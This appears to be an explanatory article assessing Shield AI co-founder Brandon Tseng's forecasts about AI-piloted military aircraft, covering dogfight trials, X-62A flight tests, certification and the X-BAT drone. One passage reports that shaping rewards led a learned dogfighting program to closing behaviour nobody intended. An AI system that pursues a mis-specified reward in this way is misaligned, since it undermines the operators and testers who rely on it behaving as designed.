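# Brandon Tseng's forecasts that AI pilots will fly most military aircraft

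## What Tseng has predicted, and how the dates have moved

Brandon Tseng is the co-founder and president of Shield AI, an American defence company that makes drones and the software that flies them. He studied engineering at the US Naval Academy and spent seven years in the Navy, mostly as an officer in the SEALs, its special operations force. In 2015 he started the company with Andrew Reiter and his brother Ryan, who had already sold a startup to Qualcomm (Fortune, 2025). By his own account, he has expected ever since that software will take over flying military aircraft and operating every other military machine.

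He also sells that software. Shield AI depends on government contracts, and Masters of Scale's *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, the transcript of a 2026 podcast interview, values the company at nearly $13 billion. In June 2026 Shield AI (2026) announced a US Air Force production contract for software to direct its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside crewed fighters. The Navy is putting $150 million into the company's own uncrewed fighter, the X-BAT, which had not yet flown when Williams (2026) reported on it that October in *Shield AI expects to fly its unmanned fighter jet within months*. Tseng's forecasts, if believed, give generals a reason to buy from Shield AI and investors a reason to fund it. The forecasts may still be right, but his confidence in them should count for little by itself.

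### What an AI pilot is

Tseng uses the term "AI pilot" to mean software aboard an aircraft that flies it and carries out a mission with no human pilot in the cockpit or on the ground. In Booz Allen's *Autonomy at the Tactical Edge* (2025) and elsewhere, he sums it up as self-driving technology that works without GPS, communications or a remote pilot.

That is more than an autopilot does. An autopilot holds an aircraft steady and follows a heading, an altitude or a string of waypoints that a person has chosen. If an enemy radar switches on ahead, the autopilot keeps flying towards it. Remote piloting adds human judgement but depends on a data link. The pilot of an MQ-9 Reaper, the large American surveillance and strike drone, steers from a ground station and loses control of the aircraft if an enemy jams the link.

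An AI pilot replaces that person. In The War Zone's *The Revolution Of AI-Enabled Autonomous Piloting With Shield AI’s Brandon Tseng*, Tseng explains that Hivemind, Shield AI's product, works with the aircraft's autopilot and mission systems as a human pilot would. His simplest example is the company's first, a small quadcopter that enters a building, loses GPS and radio, and then maps the rooms and looks for threats by itself. A human still gives it the job, and there is still a ground control station.

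### The forecasts

Tseng makes claims about when AI pilots will take over, how many there will be and how much they matter. He tends to make these claims together, but any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right, so they are worth dating and judging separately.

Tseng's oldest claim is about timing. He told The War Zone that when he started the company in 2015, he asked himself what the military of 2035 might look like and concluded that "every single asset should be powered, commanded, maneuvered, by AI by 2035". The interview is undated, but he had just announced the purchase of Sentient Vision Systems, an Australian firm, and S&P Global Market Intelligence places that deal in April 2024. He told Masters of Scale the same story two years later, again using the word "should". The evidence that he made this forecast in 2015 is therefore his own memory of it, at least nine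 years later. There is no particular reason to doubt him, since he spent August 2015 pitching the idea to investors.

"Should" is an odd word for a forecast. Tseng explained in 2024 that AI would do the job better and faster, and that a military which kept its human pilots would lose to one that had replaced them. This is advice to air forces that rests on a prediction about performance, and an air force that ignored the advice would not prove it wrong. By 24 August 2026 his wording had changed. In *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft*, an interview with the magazine War on the Rocks, Tseng (2026) recalled believing that by 2035 "every military asset would be powered and piloted by physical AI". This claim can turn out false, and Tseng evidently regards it as a prediction, since he goes on to correct the date.

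"Most military aircraft" is a charitable summary of his view, because "every single asset" includes every tanker, bomber and submarine. At times he sounds more moderate. He has compared older aircraft to desktop computers, which still exist but in far smaller numbers than phones. The blurb for WSJ's March 2026 podcast interview, *The SEAL Turned CEO*, describes a future force that mixes elite crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones.

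"Most" also depends on which aircraft are counted. If air forces bought enough one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit their targets, and equipped them with AI pilots, AI would fly most military aircraft without replacing any human fighter pilots. Tseng's vision clearly included fighters.

Tseng's later forecasts included numbers. In October 2024, MacColl (2024) quoted him in *Shield AI’s Founder on Death, Drones in Ukraine, and the AI Weapon* as saying "I want to put a million AI pilots in customers' hands", with no deadline. TBPN Digest's *Shield AI's Brandon Tseng on 10 years building AI pilots* (2025), a summary of an interview from 3 April 2025, gives the deadline as ten years. By that autumn, talking to Booz Allen, he had added "100 million in the next 20". The dates would be 2035 and 2045. These are sales targets, and he presented them that way while explaining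 that Shield AI had begun selling its development tools to other manufacturers because it could not reach such numbers alone.

In 2026 Tseng told Masters of Scale that every modern military "is going to proclaim a million-drone army" within five years, and he repeated the claim in July on Founder's Story's *He Got 30 Investor Rejections, Then Built a $2B Defense AI Company* (2026). The Masters of Scale interview is undated, but it probably belongs to the spring or early summer, because the total he gives for drones lost in the war with Iran is lower than the one he gave in August. The prediction is about what governments will announce, and a government could proclaim a million-drone army without having one. Tseng himself remarked in 2025 that Ukraine had already talked openly of building such a force.

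Tseng has made larger claims about the importance of military AI over time. In *Written Statement*, Tseng (2023) told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that AI-piloted systems "will be the greatest military deterrent of our generation". In 2026 he called AI and autonomy "the most strategic conventional deterrent technology for the next 100 years". The newer claim is narrower, since "conventional" leaves out nuclear weapons, but it covers a period several times as long. He says "will" both times, although in 2023 he added the condition that Congress fund the technology properly and America move faster than its adversaries. Nobody now alive is likely to see the hundred-year claim settled, so we can only examine the argument behind it.

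### From 2035 to 2040–2045

In the August interview, Tseng moved the date to 2040–2045, when he now expects autonomous systems to be ubiquitous in defence. He had been less firm in the preceding months, telling Masters of Scale "Maybe it takes until 2040 or 2045" and allowing in July that he might be "off by like five, 10 years". The forecast he dates to 2015, the year he founded the company, was for 20 years ahead. The new one, made 11 years later, is for 14 to 19 years ahead.

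He blames slow procurement and reluctant investors. The second explanation is weaker, because early rejections could explain a late start, but it is hard to see how they explain a delay in the 2030s. Thirty Silicon Valley investors turned him down in August 2015, but two of the next 25 said yes a year later. By October 2024 the brothers had raised over $1 billion, according to MacColl, and in July 2026 Tseng said he had just closed a $2 billion round.

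Procurement is a better explanation, and Tseng had already raised it in his 2023 statement. He complained that the Defense Department claimed to be spending $4 billion on AI, yet he could find almost no established programmes that were built on AI and aimed at deterring adversaries. Most programmes, he wrote, paid for hardware and treated software as an afterthought, if they bought it at all. Air forces also keep aircraft for decades, so "every asset" by 2035 would have meant retiring or refitting aircraft that factories are still building.

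Neither explanation involves the technology. In Tseng's account, the thesis was right and the buyers were late, but his remarks elsewhere don't fully support that. In April 2025, according to TBPN Digest's summary, he named safety certification as the hardest remaining problem. The Air Force and Navy have to be sure that a 20,000-pound aircraft, closing at 1,000 miles per hour and within 50 metres of another, will do exactly what it is supposed to do. A certifier who remains unconvinced mostly lacks evidence about how the software behaves in rare situations. Producing that evidence is engineering work, even if certification can be classed as bureaucracy.

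His dates for airliners point the same way. At a drone exhibition in Abu Dhabi, apparently in early 2024, he said it would be at least 17 years before passengers boarded an aircraft that AI piloted even in part, Zawya reported. These dates are uncertain, since he told The War Zone at around the same time that an airliner with one human pilot and an AI copilot was possible by 2033–2035. To introduce an AI copilot, Airbus would have to prove to a regulator that it was safe and reassure nervous passengers, but it would not need a Pentagon buyer. An air force whose uncrewed jets share the sky with crewed ones needs much the same proof of safety.

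### Why he thinks AI pilots matter

Tseng's case starts with jamming. A remotely piloted aircraft needs a data link, and most drones need GPS to know where they are. He says jamming blocks both on every mission in Ukraine. An aircraft flown by onboard software can keep going, though its operators don't learn what it has found until the link comes back. People with no commercial stake support this part of the argument. MacColl cites a Wall Street Journal report that drones from American startups had almost universally failed to work through electronic warfare in Ukraine.

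Predator and Reaper drones cost about $40 million each. In the Masters of Scale interview, Tseng said 40 of them had been shot down since October 2023, 26 by the Houthis in Yemen and 14 in the conflict with Iran, with weapons that cost about $1 million each. By August his total was roughly 50. Shield AI's V-BAT, a small drone that takes off vertically, also costs about $1 million, and he says it does the same mission. He was comparing their video feeds, though, and Predators also fire Hellfire missiles. In August Tseng claimed a tenfold advantage in overall cost for the V-BAT, well below the 40-to-1 ratio of the purchase prices.

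This is an argument for cheap aircraft. A cheap drone flown remotely by a human would serve just as well wherever its control link works.

Cheap aircraft are most useful in large numbers, but Tseng points out that air forces already lack pilots and says no one is going to train a million people to fly a million drones. With AI pilots, he says, one person could command many aircraft. He put the number at a hundred, a thousand or "maybe ten thousand" in the spring of 2024, a million that October, and up to thousands in July 2026. The spread of those figures suggests that nobody has measured how many aircraft one person can command.

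Also, a million drones need a million pilots only if they all fly at once. An operator who uses up three drones a day uses about a thousand in a year. Tseng himself told The War Zone that relatively few missions need even 100 aircraft in the air at the same time.

### Would drones have kept Russia out of Ukraine?

The last step in Tseng's argument is that a large enough force of drones prevents wars. He argues that nuclear weapons deter nuclear war, and that to deter lesser wars the United States has relied on stationing carrier strike groups, each an aircraft carrier and its escorts, off an adversary's coast. Rivals responded with anti-ship missiles that outrange the strike groups, and he expects millions of drones to replace them. He told Masters of Scale that Ukraine could have prevented the 2022 invasion by massing drones along its border a week before Moscow made its decision, and that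 a few hundred thousand would have been enough. "I promise you that Putin would not have invaded," he said.

Nobody can test that promise. It is somewhat plausible, since an invader who expects heavier losses is less likely to attack. But deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, and in February 2022 the Russian leadership expected a quick victory over an army whose strength it badly underrated. It might have underrated the drones too, because no one had yet seen hundreds of thousands of them stop an invasion.

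The example also has a timing problem. Tseng says that four years ago (around 2022), building an AI pilot for a one-way attack drone would have taken 150 engineers 18 months. To have one ready before the February 2022 invasion, Ukraine would have had to start in the summer of 2020. Otherwise humans would have piloted the drones on the border, and the example would support drones in general, not AI pilots specifically.

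If every modern military gets its million drones, so will any military planning an invasion. Russia, by Tseng's own figure, launches more than 200 Shahed-type attack drones a day. In *Every War Is Now a Drone War*, a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Bateman and Feldstein (2026) ask whether drones are helping defenders deter aggression or making it easier for attackers to kill civilians. Deterrence would depend on whether drones help the defender more than the attacker, and Tseng offers no argument that they do.

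If sheer numbers deter, the advantage goes to whoever can build the most, and Tseng estimates that China has two to three times the industrial capacity of the United States. He responds that America and its allies together can probably outproduce China. That is reasonable, but it makes deterrence depend on alliances and factories at least as much as on AI pilots.

The hundred years are the least plausible part. Tseng himself says the carrier deterred rivals until they found a counter to it, and he calls the defence industry "cat-and-mouse". Jamming countered drones, and the AI pilot counters jamming. It would be surprising if nobody found a counter to the AI pilot before 2126.

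### Who decides to use lethal force

Tseng predicts an air force "commanded" by AI, but he told Masters of Scale that using lethal force is "100% a human decision", and he had told MacColl in 2024 that it always would be. These positions are consistent if a human commander decides to use force and the software works out which aircraft goes where, by what route and when.

He adds that this is American policy, which slightly overstates it. The Pentagon directive that Tseng quoted to the Senate says weapons must let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but "appropriate" doesn't specify how much judgment is required. In the same statement, he called the weaponization of autonomous systems inevitable. As a precedent, he cited an anti-ship Tomahawk missile from the 1980s that could search for and attack Soviet vessels, which he described as arguably the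 first fully autonomous weapon in service.

Human approval of strikes is hard to ensure in the situation AI pilots are built for. When jamming has cut the link, no one can approve a strike as it happens. The aircraft must either hold its fire or act on approval a person gave beforehand for a kind of target, in a certain area, for a certain number of hours. With advance approval, a person has decided to use force, and the software chooses the specific targets.

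## How an AI pilot works and what flight tests have shown

Tseng's forecast depends first on software that flies well enough for an air force to trust it. Shield AI's chief technology officer, a former robotics professor at Carnegie Mellon University, divides any autonomous system into perception, cognition and action. Tseng described Hivemind to The War Zone in the same terms. Hivemind runs entirely on a computer aboard the aircraft.

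### From sensors to controls

Perception uses sensor readings to work out where the aircraft is and what is around it. One module labels objects that the cameras and other sensors detect, such as a door, a person or a missile system. Another builds a map. A "state estimation" module works out the aircraft's position, speed and orientation.

Tseng named this last module without explaining it, but engineers have a standard way to estimate position without GPS. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure each change in speed and direction, and the software adds up those changes from a known starting point. Small errors also add up, so the estimate drifts. To correct the drift, the software tracks fixed features in the camera image, such as a window frame or a road junction, and uses their apparent movement to calculate how far the aircraft has gone. This is easier inside a building, which has many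 corners to track, than over open sea.

During cognition, the software picks a manoeuvre that serves the mission, which might be to clear a building, find a radar or win a dogfight. It also coordinates the aircraft when several fly together. During action, Hivemind turns the manoeuvre into commands for the autopilot and for mission systems such as sensors.

Engineers can write much of this as ordinary rules. For dogfighting, Shield AI uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward when they turn out well, and gradually learns to favour the actions that produce the highest rewards.

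*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Lockheed Martin team trained an AI pilot in a simulator. The simulator gave a reward only for holding the enemy in the gun's sights, which an untrained program almost never does by accident, so the team added smaller rewards for useful steps such as getting into a good position behind the enemy. They trained three specialist programs, for gaining position, taking cautious shots and taking aggressive shots, plus a selector that chose among them ten times a second. The chosen specialist operated the equivalent of the stick, rudder pedals and throttle 50 times a second.

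A program also needs opponents, so Shield AI's programs play in a league against increasingly capable rivals. The company's undated case study, *Autonomy for the World*, reports millions of simulated dogfights a day.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s one-on-one. Heron Systems, a small company that Shield AI bought the following year, beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the deciding match. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) report in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that Heron's program then beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, call sign Banger, 5–0. Lockheed's program also beat an instructor-course graduate 5–0, according to Pope and colleagues.

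The contest favoured the software in several ways. The simulator gave each program the enemy's exact position, speed and orientation, without the errors of real sensors. Banger's virtual-reality headset, designed to match what the program received, displayed the enemy's distance, closing speed and relative altitude. But Banger had to read those figures while flying the aircraft, whereas the program received all of them 50 times a second.

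The simulated gun did damage without firing bullets, whenever the enemy was inside a narrow cone 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of the nose, and did more at closer range. Heron's program won mostly by aiming very accurately as the two aircraft flew towards each other. Nobody had yet trained it to follow the safety rules that real pilots observe, The Washington Times (2024) reported, so it was not penalised for near-collisions. Banger survived those opening passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring aggressively out of the plane of the turn, but still lost.

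The trials showed that a program could outmaneuver an expert in close combat, though it didn't have to find the enemy first.

### The X-62A flights

DARPA then moved the programs into the X-62A (VISTA), a two-seat F-16 that engineers can set up to handle like other aircraft. Air Force Materiel Command counts 12 flights with AI at the controls between 1 and 16 December 2022. The developers taking part were Shield AI, EpiSci, PhysicsAI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. A safety pilot was on board, and the enemies and weapons were simulated, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Tseng has called the 2022 flights the first autonomous F-16 dogfights in the real world, which overstates them because only one of the aircraft was real.

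An AI pilot first fought a crewed F-16 in flight in September 2023. The testers started with defensive set-ups, then tried offensive ones and finally nose-to-nose fights, with the aircraft passing as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Under Shield AI's rules, a fight was called off if an aircraft went below 10,000 feet or the two came within 1,000 feet of each other. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not publish who won, but it did publish the closest pass, the number of flights (21 since December 2022) and the number of lines of flight-critical software that the teams had changed (over 100,000).

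The best evidence on that comes from Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who rode in the X-62A's front seat in May 2024 and pressed a button to hand over control in ten or a dozen situations. The opposing pilot had two or three thousand hours of experience, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024) quotes Kendall calling the result "roughly an even fight." He thought the software would have done better against a less experienced pilot. Easley's *Inside the AI-Enabled Pilot that Flew Air Force Secretary Kendall* (2024) reports that Shield AI supplied the program, a direct descendant of Heron's.

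The Air Force wrongly stated in its press release that nobody on board touched the controls during the flight. Browne, Harp and two other Air Force officers questioned this claim in *Ready, Fire, Aim*, a summer 2025 article, and the Air Force corrected the release. The software could not take off, fly to the test area, set up the fight, return or land. It also needed the opposing F-16 to transmit its position continuously, which an enemy is unlikely to do. Brett Darcey, Shield AI's head of product, acknowledged to Easley that the company hadn't built the program to fly from one point to another.

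### Flights in 2026

In tests that ended in April 2026, a Lockheed Martin program on the X-62A used live data from an infrared pod to find and lock on to a T-38 training jet, which it intercepted 27 times in eight flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* gives no failure rate and no indication that the T-38 used decoys or jamming. The tests were still a large step from 2024, when humans locked on to the target and the software only flew the aircraft.

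In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI program was flying an ordinary F-16, one of a group the Air Force has fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. The pilot stays in the cockpit. Hivemind itself has moved on to aircraft with no cockpit, including Anduril's YFQ-44A. Briefly's *Shield AI says its Hivemind AI pilot just flew a drone* reports that Hivemind's first flight on the YFQ-44A included basic manoeuvres and mid-mission changes of task.

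Several organisations can now put a learned program in control of a fighter, and Shield AI isn't obviously ahead of Lockheed. This supports Tseng's forecast, because the forecast doesn't depend on his company succeeding.

### "We win 99.9% of engagements"

Tseng made this claim about Shield AI's fighter software in an April 2024 interview, which The War Zone published as sponsored content. He added that the software was "the worst that it will ever be". He didn't say who the opponents were or where the fights took place.

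The fights behind the 99.9% win rate must have been almost entirely in simulation. That rate means one loss in a thousand fights. The X-62A had made 21 publicly reported AI test flights by then, and even a dozen fights per flight, as on Kendall's, would total only about 250, including some flown by other developers' software. Humans could hardly have fought it often enough either, so most of the opponents it beat were presumably other programs. The fights were probably one-on-one dogfights at close range, since Shield AI had trained this software for those.

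Kendall's remark, "roughly an even fight," came a month later and described a fight against one good pilot in a real aircraft. Shield AI's standard for letting a program fly was also much lower than 99.9%. The program had to win over 90% of the simulated fights it began with an advantage and be destroyed in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. The 99.9% figure may well be true of some set of simulated fights, but it is not evidence that the software beats human pilots that often. Kendall also noted that uncrewed jets would mostly fight at longer range anyway.

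The claim that today's AI pilot is "the worst that it will ever be" is also doubtful. Software doesn't lose skill over time, but its opponents can learn how to beat it. Browne and colleagues cite KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, which lost more than 97% of its games against opponents that exploited a blind spot.

### Moving the software to new aircraft

Shield AI took three years to get its software flying on the F-16 and 120 days on the Firejet, a small jet drone made by Kratos. Tseng said in August 2026 that two engineers now need less than two weeks to build an AI pilot for a one-way attack drone and fly it. He credits the software's architecture and says about 90% of it carries over from one machine to the next.

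The tasks are very different, though. The F-16 had people on board and another crewed jet nearby, and the software had to dogfight. The Firejet carries nobody. A one-way attack drone doesn't have to land, and if the software fails on a test flight, the company loses a cheap aircraft that it already planned to destroy.

The F-16 also came first, when the test aircraft and procedures were new to everyone. Lockheed needed only three months to install its program on the X-62A for the 2026 tests and finish the ground checks. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper by an Air Force test pilot, mentions another team that trained a new type of program and had it flying a real aircraft within six months. So some of the speed-up that Tseng attributes to Hivemind is available to his competitors.

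A fairer comparison would use the same aircraft. Tseng guesses that the same drone software would have taken 150 engineers 18 months around 2022, which implies that the work has shrunk almost 3,000-fold, but nobody carried out that project. The number of aircraft is harder to dispute. Hivemind had flown on six types by April 2024, and in August 2026 Tseng counted more than 30 platforms across air, sea and land.

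### Why certification is hard

Tseng has named safety certification as the hardest problem left. With a conventional autopilot, an engineer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that meet it and test those lines. This isn't possible with a learned program, because its behaviour isn't written out in code. Each of Lockheed's three specialised dogfighting programs was a network of 12,288 artificial neurons, and its behaviour came from the combined strengths of all the connections between them. Nobody can read those strengths and predict what the aircraft will do in a new situation.

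DeMay and colleagues warn that the extra rewards engineers add to speed up learning often encourage behaviour that nobody intended. In the X-62A, pilots found that Shield AI's program closed in too fast for a gun shot. Because a pilot was there to notice the problem, the engineers could fix it by adding a limit on closing speed that depended on range, and the next flights went better.

Showing that an AI pilot is reliable through flight tests alone takes many flights. A program that flew 21 times without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 13%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 flights without a failure, all with the same software, and the X-62A teams kept changing theirs. Simulators can run that many flights, and Shield AI tests its programs first in simulation, then connected to real aircraft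 hardware on the ground, and then in supervised flight. But the company says that simulation and flight don't match one to one.

Testers therefore also limit the software through run-time assurance, in which a simpler program that engineers can analyse monitors the aircraft and intervenes near a limit, whatever the AI pilot commands. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe one they built for the X-62A. It needs a mathematical model of the aircraft, a limit such as a minimum altitude, and a backup manoeuvre such as a return to level flight. It continually calculates how much margin would remain before the limit if the aircraft began the backup manoeuvre now. When the margin is large, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the program blends in more of the backup manoeuvre, which takes over completely when no margin is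 left.

Researchers tested the safety filter in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and area, and the filter kept the aircraft within them every time. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, a 2024 paper, describes a similar filter restraining a learned program, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The Air Force tested further safety rules for autonomous aircraft on the actual X-62A in 2026, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*.

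A minimum altitude is easy to write as a number. No such formula tells the software whether the aircraft ahead is hostile.

### The case against fully autonomous fighters

Browne and colleagues doubt that fully autonomous combat aircraft are feasible in the near term. A fighter pilot's displays sometimes mark friendly aircraft as enemies or show aircraft that aren't there, and experienced pilots learn to notice these errors. The officers see no sign that software can do this, and the dogfight tests didn't check for it because they gave the software the enemy's position.

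Combat data is also scarce. The last two documented American kills of crewed fighters in air combat came in 1999 and 2017, so the software must learn largely from simulations, which contain only the tactics and weapons their designers knew about. An enemy can also try to fool the software. In one experiment the officers cite, almost invisible changes to radar images made recognition software misidentify military vehicles such as tanks up to 64% of the time.

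These are good reasons to distrust a dogfight score, but the officers seem to overstate the problems when they call them "closer to insurmountable barriers than mere technical hurdles". They use self-driving cars as a warning, yet Waymo was already carrying paying passengers without drivers in several American cities when their article appeared. The infrared intercepts of April 2026 also dealt with a small part of the perception problem.

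Tseng takes almost the opposite view. In April 2025 he said AI pilots' performance was already superhuman, according to TBPN Digest, so the main work left is proving that they are safe. That proof wouldn't address the officers' concern, though, because an aircraft can stay within every limit and still be fooled.

The Air Force has become more cautious. In early 2023 its leaders wanted its uncrewed jets to be able to operate without a link to a human. By late 2024 Kendall said that a jet that lost communications would return to base by default. That would give up the main advantage Tseng claims for AI pilots.

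### Tseng's product dates

In April 2024 Tseng told The War Zone that Shield AI would deliver a version of its software that flies four V-BATs as a team by the end of that year, in the last quarter. He also said that Hivemind would fly Kratos's Valkyrie, a larger jet drone than the Firejet, in 2024, and that an AI pilot for jets would go on sale in the last quarter of 2025.

He wouldn't name the V-BAT customer, so outsiders can't easily check the first date. In late October 2024, with about two months left in the year, Easley reported that Shield AI had finished a first phase of Firejet flights and was still working towards the Valkyrie.

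Tseng's date for jets is hard to judge because a product can be on sale before anyone buys it. Shield AI announced an Air Force production contract in June 2026, about six months after that quarter ended. If his date was wrong, it was off by months, much less than the five to ten years he has added to his forecast for the military as a whole.

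## X-BAT, the jet Shield AI is building around its software

Other companies built all the jets that Hivemind has flown so far. Shield AI unveiled its own jet, the X-BAT, at an event in Washington on 21 October 2025. It takes off and lands standing on its tail. The X-BAT is a more direct test of Tseng's forecast than any small drone, because Shield AI wants it to do a fighter's job without a crewed aircraft nearby.

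### What the company promised

Shield AI (2025) announced a range of more than 2,000 nautical miles with a full load. The Aviationist's *Shield AI Unveils X-BAT VTOL Stealth Drone* (2025) gives a length of 26 feet, a wingspan of 39 feet and a ceiling above 50,000 feet. X-BAT would carry weapons inside the aircraft and on external mounts, and the company's renderings included the AIM-174B, a very long-range air-to-air missile. These were all design targets. No X-BAT had flown, though engineers had tested models in a wind tunnel.

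X-BAT's target price is about $27 million per aircraft, according to Tirpak's *A New Kind of CCA?* (2025). Shield AI expected to need about $1 billion to make X-BAT operational, according to Bloomberg Law's *Shield AI Debuts Plans for New AI-Powered Fighter Jet* (2025).

Shield AI promised purchase and lifetime costs "an order-of-magnitude lower" than those of fifth-generation jets such as the F-35. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Develops X-BAT Vertical Takeoff Drone* puts an F-35A at about $100 million, so X-BAT would cost roughly a quarter as much to buy, not a tenth. A tenfold saving would have to come from running costs. Those would probably be lower, because air forces fly crewed jets constantly to keep their pilots in practice, and an AI pilot can practise in a simulator.

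The price may also rise. In April 2026, company officials talked of buying 10 to 20 X-BATs for the price of one B-21 bomber, about $550 million. That is $27 million to $55 million per X-BAT.

### How a tail-sitter flies

X-BAT has no landing gear. A trailer tips it upright for take-off, and an external battery starts its single engine, a General Electric F110, the type used in many F-16s. The engine's afterburner burns extra fuel in the exhaust to raise the thrust to about 29,000 pounds, and the aircraft must weigh less than that to lift off.

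Shield AI's published specifications don't include a take-off weight. If the aircraft weighed 25,000 pounds, to take an illustrative figure, its thrust would exceed its weight by 4,000 pounds, and after ten seconds it would be climbing at about 35 miles per hour. Another 2,000 pounds of fuel or weapons would halve that surplus. Hot weather would reduce it further, because jet engines produce less thrust in warm air.

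Flaps and rudders only work when air is flowing quickly over them, so at take-off X-BAT steers with its exhaust. *The Life of AVEN* (Vallabhaneni, 2026) describes a nozzle that can point the exhaust in any direction. Pointing it to one side pushes the tail the other way and turns the nose. The flight computer has to keep making these corrections, like a person balancing a broom on one palm. General Electric built the nozzle in the 1990s to make an F-16 more agile, and it flew 95 times. The F-16 could still use its wings and tail for control, but a hovering X-BAT has little besides the nozzle to keep it upright.

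Once X-BAT is high enough, it tips towards level flight and gains speed until the wings carry its weight. The engine then only has to overcome drag, so it no longer needs the afterburner.

To land, X-BAT pulls its nose up sharply until it is vertical again and the engine is holding it up. It approaches the trailer from the side, makes contact and powers up into a latch. Armor Harris, the chief designer, who previously worked on landing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, says in TWZ's *The Rise Of X-BAT* that it lands without the afterburner to avoid melting things on the ground.

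An F110 produces only about 17,000 pounds of thrust without its afterburner. If X-BAT took off at 25,000 pounds, it would have to shed more than 8,000 pounds of fuel and weapons before it could land that way. On a normal mission it would burn most of that weight as fuel. But if something broke a minute after take-off, it would still be far too heavy and would have to dump fuel or use the afterburner to land.

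### The hardest phases, and what the X-13 showed

Pulling up to vertical is difficult because the airframe can block the air going into the engine. Harris called this one of the trickiest parts of the design. X-BAT has an extra intake on its back that opens for vertical flight, and Shield AI has planned the flight path to keep air flowing in. The company has tested the manoeuvre in a wind tunnel.

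The final descent may be harder, because the thrust has to match the weight closely and the wings catch the wind. Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, a think tank, thinks that landing dependably in anything stronger than a two-knot breeze would be "an amazing technical feat", according to DroneXL (2026).

Her threshold seems too low for a steady wind. Suppose X-BAT weighs 16,000 pounds when it lands and presents 500 square feet to the wind. A steady 20-knot wind would push on it with very roughly 800 pounds of force, which it could resist by leaning about three degrees. Gusts are harder to handle because the aircraft has to change its lean before it drifts into something, and at sea the deck moves as well.

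Shield AI's experience comes from its much smaller, propeller-driven V-BAT, which also lands on its tail. DroneXL reports that the V-BAT has flown more than 130 sorties over Ukraine. But in June 2026, one severed a Romanian naval officer's fingers while landing.

There is also a precedent with a jet, the experimental X-13 Vertijet, of which Ryan Aeronautical built two in the 1950s. In 1957 one rose from its trailer, flew level, returned and hooked back on. This is good evidence that a jet can perform the whole sequence. The pilot had to land while lying on his back, so the landing should be easier for a computer.

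The X-13 couldn't carry a useful load or fly far, even with a thrust-to-weight ratio of roughly 1.4 (about 10,000 pounds of thrust for a little over 7,000 pounds of weight). At the assumed weight, X-BAT's ratio is below 1.2. Modern engines are much better, but X-BAT has to carry weapons and enough fuel to fly 2,000 miles with less thrust for its weight.

### The case for doing without runways

Tseng calls airpower without runways "the holy grail of deterrence". Shield AI says that in its wargames the United States loses more aircraft on the ground than in the air. China can crater runways with missiles, and fighters based farther back depend on tanker aircraft that China can also threaten. Tseng has a similar worry about carriers and anti-ship missiles.

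Harris plans to spread X-BATs out by building five trailers for every aircraft, so an enemy wouldn't know where the next jet would land. He also wants to put X-BATs on ships that can't operate ordinary jets, and says an amphibious assault ship could hold 60.

Even without a runway, X-BATs would need other support that an air base provides. If each mission burns 8,000 pounds of fuel, about 1,200 gallons, ten X-BATs flying twice a day would need some 24,000 gallons a day, or around five large tanker trucks. They would also need weapons of up to 2,000 pounds, people to load them and mechanics who can look after a fighter engine. Mike Holmes, a retired general who ran the Air Force's Air Combat Command, points out that trucks would have to bring the fuel and weapons to every hidden site. An enemy who couldn't find the aircraft could look for the trucks. Some analysts say past studies found that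 large trailers for jet fighters struggle off-road, according to Inside Unmanned Systems.

Take-off also blasts the ground with afterburner exhaust. The trailer has a deflector that sends the exhaust in a known direction. This is easy to manage in an empty field, but on a small warship the crew would have to keep people, weapons and helicopters out of the way.

Shield AI describes X-BAT as "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose in combat. But losing a $27 million X-BAT to a $1 million missile would be almost as bad a trade as the Reaper losses that Tseng complains about. X-BAT should be harder to hit than a Reaper because it is faster and stealthier, though nobody outside the programme can yet say how much harder.

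### The redesign and the schedule

By April 2026 Shield AI had changed the X-BAT's shape. The original's wings had a kinked front edge, like a kite. TWZ's *X-BAT Autonomous VTOL ‘Fighter’ Looks Dramatically Different* (2026) describes the new design as an arrowhead with straight, more sharply swept edges, which looks better suited to high speed. Harris said the changes came from test data.

The aircraft may also have grown. In October 2025 Harris called it about a third of the size of an F/A-18. When the company showed its first full-scale prototype in November 2026, *Shield AI Reveals First Full-Scale Prototype X-BAT VTOL Fighter Drone* (Greet, 2026) described it as about half the size of an F-35. These comparisons are loose, but the engine is the same, so any extra weight leaves less spare thrust for take-off.

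Tseng gave the latest schedule to Newdick and Seck (2026) for *X-BAT VTOL “Fighter” Drone Nears First Flight*, published on 7 December, when X-BAT had still not flown.

| Milestone | Plan in October 2025 | Plan in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical flight tests | Autumn 2026 | Engine runs under way in Kansas, then tethered tests; untethered flight in February or March 2027 |
| Operational use | 2028 | Early operational capability in 2029 |
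| Production | 2029 | Production ramp starts in 2029 |

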